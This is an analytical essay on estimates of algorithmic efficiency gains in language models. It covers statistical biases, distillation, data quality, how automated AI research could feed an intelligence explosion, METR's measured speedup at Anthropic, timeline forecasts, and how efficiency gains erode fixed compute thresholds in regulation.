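The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5 times per year. But the effect for the period in between is 0.702, which would mean the whole gain came early and nothing improved afterwards. That seems unlikely, so the data probably cannot support a precise yearly rate. With only the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives a total gain of 2.2 times instead of 7.5, and the period effect is no longer statistically significant.

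The differences between models are much larger than the shared gain. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the most efficient developers needed about 1/61 as much compute as small developers to reach the same score. Even among one developer's models, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for date.

### The estimates side by side

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates and put progress at about 10 times per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho based this figure on judgement and says it might change from day to day. It is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. In the survey *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland likewise finds that most estimates at fixed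 performance lie between 2.5 and 3.5 times per year, but settles on 6.3.

The latest estimate is lower, at 2.5 times per year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes a weighted average of four earlier results. Half the weight goes to the inference-price estimate because the paper is mainly about the cost of running models. Another input, only 1.09 times per year, is the part of Gundlach and colleagues' retraining gain that does not depend on scale. Without it, the average would be about 3 times per year. The average leaves out the estimates by Scher and by Ho and colleagues, which are both higher.

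| Source | Data | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023 | scaling law with date | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | capability against compute | 6 | 1–50 (across model families) |
| Ho and colleagues | same | least compute | 10 | 2–400 (across capability levels) |
| Scher | models from 2023–2025 | least compute | 16–57 | 2–200 (80%, around a judgement of 20) |
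| Gundlach and colleagues | prices, 2024–2025 | price for a fixed score | about 3 | 1.5–6.8 (90%, one benchmark) |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | earlier studies | judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | regression with developer effects | about 3.5 | not given |
| Tadepalli | four earlier estimates | weighted average | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

Several of these figures are close to 3 times per year, but they don't all measure the same thing. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares the 2024 estimate, the price-based estimate and a guess of 4 times per year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which correspond to halving times of 8, 7.5 and 6 months. The 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict Wikipedia text, and the price-based estimate on what it costs to have them answer science questions. These rates need not be equal,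 so one estimate does little to confirm the other.

### Selection bias

The 2024 equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could bias the result. Keeping only the data term and taking logarithms, the true relationship would be

ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β · g_D · T − β · ε,

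where ε measures how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year. Nobody observes ε, so the fitted equation leaves it out. The rate of progress is the coefficient on time divided by β, and an error in β carries over to it.

The bias could go in either direction. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the fit will attribute some of the methods' effect to data, so the estimate of β will be too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. If developers with better methods use less data because they need less to stay ahead of their rivals, the estimate of β will be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

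Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, with a true growth rate of 45% per year. The fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much methods vary within a year, which Whitfill had to assume.

The most damaging part of the argument is that the 2024 study estimates β at 0.04, while experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37. If the experimental value is right, the study overstates the growth rate about ninefold, and its estimate falls from 2.6 times per year to 1.1. Ho, the study's first author, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

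The factor of nine is probably too large, though, because only the experimental exponent comes from a law with a floor. Suppose the loss is 2.6, the floor is 1.7, and limited data accounts for half of the difference. Doubling the data then lowers the loss by 3.9%. In the equation without a floor, doubling the data lowers the loss by 1.4% if the data term is half the total. The two reductions differ by a factor of three, which would still reduce the estimate to about 1.4 times per year.

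*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a related explanation. About 80% of its models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and in much of that range the two kinds of scaling law have similar slopes. The paper offers less support for the idea that the missing floor matters, because versions with a floor gave similar exponents, but it reports that the data determine the floor poorly. Whitfill describes the ninefold figure as a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

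Some newer methods avoid part of the problem. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three model families, each trained with a single recipe, so differences in method cannot distort it, although these families may not represent other models. Mertens and colleagues' developer effects remove lasting differences between companies but not differences between one company's models, and a company may well give its largest budgets to its most promising recipes. Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the method at random.

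### Unknown training compute

The training compute figures for many of the most important models are outsiders' estimates. Mertens and colleagues took the sizes of some large proprietary models from a website that publishes guesses about them. Their main conclusions held when they left those models out.

Errors in compute estimates do more harm when a method relies on the lowest estimate. Suppose ten models used the same amount of compute, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest of the ten estimates will, on average, be about a third of the true amount. Most noise averages out with more data, but this error grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain a very low estimate. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an efficiency gain of 200 times per year, before Scher corrected a few of the compute estimates.

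Leaving out models with uncertain compute causes a different error. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher left it out for lack of a reliable compute figure. If so, including o1 would have made the line for that level start lower and fall less steeply.

The usual compute figures also cover only pretraining. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in the data, with exceptions such as Grok 4. As developers use more compute for post-training, leaving it out will make newer models look more efficient than they are.

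### Training for the test

Developers can train a model on material that resembles a benchmark, which improves its score on that benchmark more than it improves its general ability. Developers of newer models have had more opportunity to do this, since some of the benchmarks did not exist when the older models were trained. Scher's index includes tasks that require a model to use software tools, which few developers trained for in 2023.

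On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found a shared gain of 11 times instead of 7.5, and a spread within developers of 186-fold instead of 41-fold. These larger figures would be expected if some developers had concentrated on mathematics and others had not, but they could also reflect a real improvement in mathematical ability.

Scher replies that old benchmarks have the opposite fault, because they no longer test what people use models for. Ho thinks targeted training should lower the estimates only slightly, since models that improve on benchmarks usually improve elsewhere too. The 2024 study is less affected because it measured how well models predict ordinary text.

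### Distillation

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30 times excludes the compute used to train the teacher, BERT.

If a teacher model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and a student model then matches it with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the apparent gain is 33 times. Someone starting from nothing would have to train both, which takes 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the teacher alone. The student therefore saves compute only for those who already have access to the teacher.

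Leaving out the compute used to train a larger parent model can affect the published figures considerably. Mertens and colleagues find that the least compute with which a major developer reached 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. The model at the end of that trend is Minitron 4B, which NVIDIA made by pruning and distilling a larger model. The 50-fold figure does not include the larger model's training.

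In their main analysis, which excluded distilled models, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold per year. Including those models lowered the estimate to fivefold. The small difference is only weak evidence that distillation has little effect on the estimate, because developers often do not disclose whether they used it, and some of the remaining models may also have been distilled.

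Scher argues that estimates of catch-up should include distilled models, because developers who are catching up will use existing models if they can. That seems right when estimating how soon a capability will take little compute to reach. But an estimate that includes distillation will be too high as a measure of how far better methods can advance the frontier, because frontier developers have no stronger model to distill from.

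### Better data

Beren Millidge argues that most of the measured progress comes from better training data. According to Epoch AI's summary of the argument, developers once trained on barely filtered web pages but now use carefully processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. They also pay heavily for it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars.

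Ho finds this largely persuasive, partly because the alternative is hard to believe. At 10 times per year, efficiency would have improved nearly a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their architectures are broadly similar. By Byrnes's guesses, data also accounts for about 45% of the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, measured on a logarithmic scale and leaving out cheaper hardware.

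The statistical estimates cannot test Millidge's argument, because better text and better use of the same text both appear as growth in D_eff. In the 2024 fit, nearly all progress falls in the data term, but Ho gives this apparent support for Millidge little weight because small changes to the fitting procedure can move most of the progress to the parameter term.

Experiments are more informative than observational estimates. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, newer text helped more than newer training recipes. With the text held fixed, gains were below 2 times per year both in that paper and in Gundlach's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun. Both results concern small models, but they suggest that methods alone improve efficiency by less than the 3 to 10 times per year in most observational estimates.

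Better data may not explain all of the progress. Ho notes that some studies find very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic text. Gains that grow with scale could explain some of this progress, since the training runs in these datasets also grew. Ho doubts that either explanation fully accounts for the numbers.

### Why these figures cannot isolate an optimizer

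All of these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a residual, the improvement left over after accounting for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain, which economists use to measure technological progress. The residual combines the effects of changes in the optimizer, architecture, data and learning-rate schedule with any errors in the compute estimates.

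Estimating the optimizer's contribution separately would require models that differ in their optimizer but are otherwise comparable. Few exist, because for years nearly every large language model used Adam or AdamW. Developers who have since adopted Muon, such as Moonshot AI with Kimi K2, also changed their models' data and architecture.

The gain is also small compared with the variation between models. If the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found within developers follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3. Detecting a 1.4-fold gain at two standard errors would then take about 150 models trained with Muon and 150 otherwise similar ones trained with AdamW. Detecting a 1.1-fold gain would take more than 1,800 of each.

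*Algorithmic progress in language models* tried to isolate the effect of one innovation, the Transformer, using 103 models that had it and 127 that did not. It estimated a compute-efficiency gain of 7.2 times, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. An interval that wide could not show whether an optimizer had any effect. The paper concludes that experiments are better suited to measuring specific innovations.

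## How efficiency gains enter forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters seldom need to know which optimizer a developer uses. They need the combined rate at which better methods and larger training runs improve models, and they usually express it as growth in effective compute. Effective compute is the training computation C multiplied by A, the compute-efficiency gain over a reference year's methods:

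effective compute = C × A.

A training run that uses 10^25 FLOP and methods three times as efficient as those of 2023 has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because a developer using 2023's methods would need that much computation to match the result.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their yearly growth rates multiply too. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.2 times per year. If better methods and data multiply efficiency by 3 each year, effective compute grows 12.6 times per year. If they multiply it by 10, Anson Ho's best guess, effective compute grows 42 times per year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods and data account for 43% of the growth at the lower rate and 62% at the higher one.

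Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone to require 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. The milestone is 2.7 years away if effective compute grows 12.6-fold per year and 1.8 years away if it grows 42-fold. This difference of almost a year comes entirely from the dispute over algorithmic progress.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, converts such rates into doublings. An R-fold gain over t years is log₂(R) / t doublings per year, so a threefold annual gain is about 1.6 doublings per year and a tenfold gain is about 3.3. Lu also models a developer whose hardware and power budget stays the same each year. With Lu's scaling exponent of 0.063 and no efficiency gains, the accumulated compute lowers excess loss by 11% in five years. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, excess loss falls by 18% over the same period.

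### What one optimizer is worth

A one-off gain corresponds to a certain number of months of ordinary algorithmic progress:

months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly progress).

| One-off gain | Months at 3 times per year | Months at 10 times per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 7.0 | 3.3 |

The first two rows show the gains that careful comparisons have found for matrix-preconditioned optimizers, and the last shows the gain that Moonshot AI claims for Muon. Even that claimed gain equals only about half a year of progress.

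The effect on a forecast date is smaller still, because training compute is growing at the same time. If effective compute grows 12.6-fold per year, a 1.4-fold efficiency gain brings the milestone forward by 1.6 months. A reduction in steps that comes only from larger batches may shorten the run, but it does not bring the milestone forward in this accounting because the total FLOP is unchanged.

A forecaster should not add a new optimizer's gain to the trend, because the yearly rate already includes gains like it. Sustaining a threefold efficiency gain per year using only independent gains of 1.4 times each would take a little over three of them every year. With gains of 1.1 times each, it would take between eleven and twelve. A new optimizer would raise the forecast only if its gain were larger than those behind the past trend, or if it came in addition to the usual number of them.

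### Why separate gains do not multiply

Suppose three papers report compute-efficiency gains of 1.4 for an optimizer, 1.3 for a change in architecture and 1.5 for a way of filtering data. The product is 2.73, which equals 11 months of progress if efficiency triples each year. A developer who adopted all three would probably gain less than 2.73.

Some of the gains may overlap, as those from separate changes to the Transformer did in the retraining experiments. The papers may also have all compared their methods with the same undertuned AdamW. If tuning alone was worth a factor of 1.15, the product counts that factor three times, and removing it each time would leave a combined gain of 1.8. The three experiments may also have used different model sizes, and if a gain shrinks with scale, the product should use its value in the large run. Most optimizers are also alternatives to one another.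 A weight matrix is normally trained with only one, so ten optimizers with a gain of 1.4 each would not give the combined gain of 29 that multiplying them implies.

Multiplying algorithmic gains by compute growth can count the same improvement twice. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its processors' theoretical speed. When it buys more processors, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. They might fairly describe their work as a 1.5-fold gain, but an outsider who multiplies the larger number of processors by 1.5 will overestimate the company's effective compute. The same happens when a new chip supports lower-precision arithmetic and engineers make training work with it, because the chip's higher speed already includes the saving.

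Byrnes uses this to question Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about fourfold per year. Amodei wrote that frontier companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2, sometimes of 2 and occasionally of 10. A fourfold annual gain sustained for seven years compounds to a factor of about 16,000, which Byrnes finds hard to believe. He thinks improvements to the learning algorithm since the Transformer total less than a factor of 10. Commenters replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, concedes that Amodei knows far more about it, and the true total may include gains from data and long documents that are hard to express as a single factor. The point about double counting holds either way. Lu likewise splits efficiency into factors for chips, number formats, architecture and software, and warns that they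 interact so strongly that their product is at best a rough guide.

### Returns to software research

So far the rate of progress has been a fixed number. A forecast of what happens when AI systems do the research needs to relate progress to research effort. The usual model is

A = constant × R^r,

where R is cumulative research effort and r is the returns to software research. Doubling R multiplies efficiency by 2^r. With r = 1, twice the effort gives twice the efficiency, and with r = 2 it gives four times the efficiency.

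Suppose AI systems take over all the research, and the amount they do per year is proportional to A, because more efficient methods allow more or better AI researchers on the same hardware. Then

dR/dt = k · A = k′ · R^r,

where k and k′ are constants. Each doubling of R requires twice as much effort as the one before, but the researchers work 2^r times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. If the first doubling takes a year and r is 1.5, the next takes 8.5 months and the one after that 6 months. If r is 0.5, the next takes 17 months and the one after that two years. Above r = 1, progress accelerates by itself, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Below it, progress slows down unless something else adds effort. Real progress would eventually run into limits that the formula leaves out.

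The value of r comes from dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale:

r = ln(yearly progress) / ln(yearly growth of R).

A higher measured rate of progress therefore raises r. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, reports that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, and credits Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with pointing out that these estimates assume progress of only 3 times per year. Ho now favors 10 times per year and expects that using the higher rate will raise r several-fold. In the formula above, this change multiplies r by ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1, regardless of how fast effort grows.

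Scale-dependent gains have the opposite effect. The formula attributes all the measured progress to research, but if the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, some of the progress comes from building larger data centres. The retraining experiments imply that scaling alone would increase the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by a factor of about 1.8 per year. The next table removes that factor and assumes, for illustration, that research effort triples every year.

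| Measured progress per year | r if research gets all the credit | r after removing 1.8 times per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

If efficiency grows threefold a year, the correction lowers r from the threshold of 1 to well below it, but if efficiency grows tenfold a year, r stays above 1. The factor of 1.8 is also doubtful, because it applies only to progress measured against LSTMs and depends on an exponent fitted over a narrow range. A change in either measurement that is well within its error can therefore determine whether this model predicts an explosion.

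Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, but still possible. Researchers might find methods that scale better than the Transformer, or many small gains that work at any scale. Better data could also raise capabilities without larger training runs, and Ho notes that models had recently improved a lot while training compute grew little. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year of automating AI research at about 15%.

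### Experiments and parallel work

The simple model also treats researchers as the only input to research, leaving out the compute they need to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other ideas look useless until models are large. Ho suggests, for example, that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time.

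A common way to include experiments is to make research progress depend on both inputs:

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes these exponents from a model by Ryan Greenblatt. Ten times the labour with the same compute multiplies research progress by 10^0.55, or 3.5. If AI labour grows in proportion to A while experiment compute stays fixed, each doubling of R takes less time than the last only when 0.55 × r is above 1, so r must exceed 1.8 instead of 1. Of the four values in the table, only 2.1 is still high enough.

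That threshold may be too strict, since more efficient methods also reduce the compute needed for experiments. If each test at a given level of performance takes a third of the compute, a developer can run three times as many. But tests of whether a method works in the largest runs have to be large themselves, and the compute they need does not fall in this way.

Even with unlimited compute, millions of AI researchers might not be able to work at full effect. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a collection of the group's research, summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that how well research can be divided, coordinated and recombined could limit progress after automation, and that models of an intelligence explosion leave this out. If 10% of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, such as waiting for one experiment before designing the next, extra researchers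 can shorten the other 90% but can never finish the project more than ten times as fast. AI researchers who also think faster could shorten the sequential part, but they would still have to wait for training runs.

The exponents and the value of r are hard to estimate from historical data because labour, experiment compute and training compute all grew together. In a November 2025 essay in the same collection, Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the debate relies on less reliable data than most participants realise and needs experiments. One possible experiment is to restrict some researchers' compute and measure how much their progress slows.

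### A measured speedup at one company

Forecasters got a more direct measurement in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The news summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including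 models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The factor of 2 measures growth in capability, so it is not a compute-efficiency gain. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works out what it implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. When methods account for a share s of the original growth, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before to double total growth. The shares of 43% and 62% calculated earlier give 3.3 and 2.6, close to Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

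Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but this is only weak evidence for the calculation because it is self-reported. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic had published an earlier survey of this kind without making clear what it asked or how long people spent answering.

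METR's attribution of the speedup to AI is harder to check than the speedup itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025, and two critics have proposed what those factors might be.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments, and that counting this increase lowers AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. A rough calculation with the exponents above gives a similar answer. If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The distinction matters for a forecast even if AI also caused the compute purchases, because a company cannot buy processors as quickly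 as it can copy software.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), suggests instead that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training for reasoning. Anthropic's models also sped up once, by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the link between reasoning and faster progress. It found acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models.

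The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. If reasoning training caused a one-time change of pace, progress should continue at the new rate. If AI labour caused it, progress should accelerate further as the models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this. The published data do not yet show which explanation is right, since both predict roughly the doubling that METR measured.

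### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has built these quantities into a detailed model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

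The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder would take. Originally, this estimate was based on time horizons, the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete. Time horizons proved a poor guide because nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They extrapolate the uplift minus 1, so a doubling from 0.5 to 1 means that programmers go from working 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast.

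METR's report changed the forecasts three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Even in its most aggressive August forecast, the group had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

The main milestone in the update is a superhuman AI researcher. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The group used several methods to predict its arrival:

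| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending research uplift per point of benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, given a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

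Adding the assumption that the speedup was only 1.2 in May 2026 makes the full model's forecast later, because it implies slower growth than the model usually produces before reaching 1.7. All the forecasters in the group now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

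Most of the methods agree to within about a year, but they are not independent, because they draw heavily on one company's benchmarks, staff reports and automation figures. The full model takes 1.7 as the effect of AI on research, which is the wrong starting number if nostalgebraist is right that reasoning training explains most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues say they do not yet know why their earlier model was so far off, and describe their analysis of the possible reasons as highly preliminary. The update is therefore good evidence that progress at Anthropic has been faster than the group expected, but weaker evidence about how quickly it will accelerate.

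### From a small training script to the frontier

Developers also test research ability directly and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In some of these tests, the model has to make a small training program run faster. Others cover related tasks, such as optimising low-level code, and developers express each passing score as the time a skilled person would need to reach it. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model passed two of three AI research tasks at a level that would take a person more than 40 hours to reach.

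A large speedup on such a script is easy to mistake for algorithmic progress. If the script uses 2% of a processor's theoretical speed, a model that writes better code could make it up to 50 times faster without changing how the network learns. A frontier run that already uses 40% could become at most 2.5 times faster this way. Byrnes guesses that this kind of optimisation might give a 20-fold speedup over a hasty first version, but only about 3-fold over code that engineers have worked on for many months. To count toward A, a speedup has to reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given loss, which a test that records only time cannot measure.

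The small scale also makes the task easier. A script that finishes in minutes lets an AI agent try hundreds of changes and keep whatever works. In the NanoGPT speedrun, agents made thousands of runs and beat the human record mainly by combining and tuning known methods. Developers cannot search this way at 10^25 FLOP, where they may get only one attempt. Choosing which small-scale result to trust in a large run is a different skill, which a speedup score does not measure.

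These tests are better evidence about labour than about efficiency. A model that does 40 hours of optimisation work unaided can take over part of a researcher's job, whether or not the resulting code is useful elsewhere. An analysis of real work in Epoch AI's collection suggests the same. It covers the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Turning such a figure into a forecast requires knowing how much of the research is coding and how much the other work slows progress.

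### Fixed compute thresholds

Algorithmic progress also weakens rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk, and that it gives inspectors something they can check. But the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. This is how much it would take to match a model that needed exactly 10^25 FLOP when the threshold was set:

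| Years later | At 3 times per year | At 10 times per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |

A year after regulators set a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, developers could train an equally capable model with much less compute. To keep covering the same capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold every year by the rate of algorithmic progress, which estimates put at about 2 to 50 times per year. An optimizer that made training 1.4 times as efficient would by itself reduce the compute needed from 10^25 to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

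The worry is that others will reproduce an existing capability, so the relevant rate is how quickly the compute needed to do that falls. This may be faster than progress at the frontier. But scale-dependent gains help small training runs less, so the compute needed may fall more slowly for developers with little of it. A threshold on pretraining alone also misses the compute developers use for later training or for running the model. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may eventually have to cover those uses too.

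Algorithmic progress makes an international limit on training compute harder to verify over time. Inspectors can check a data centre's records and argue that too few unverified processor-hours remain for a forbidden run. But if an agreement bans runs above 10^25 FLOP and each country could hide up to 10^24, efficiency gains of 3 times per year would make the hidden compute enough to reach the capability the ban was meant to prevent after 2.1 years. At 10 times per year, it would be enough after one year. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, along with methods for spreading one training run across many small data centres. Tadepalli's argument is a reason to also limit the compute that developers use for experiments, which would slow the discovery of more efficient methods as well as their use.
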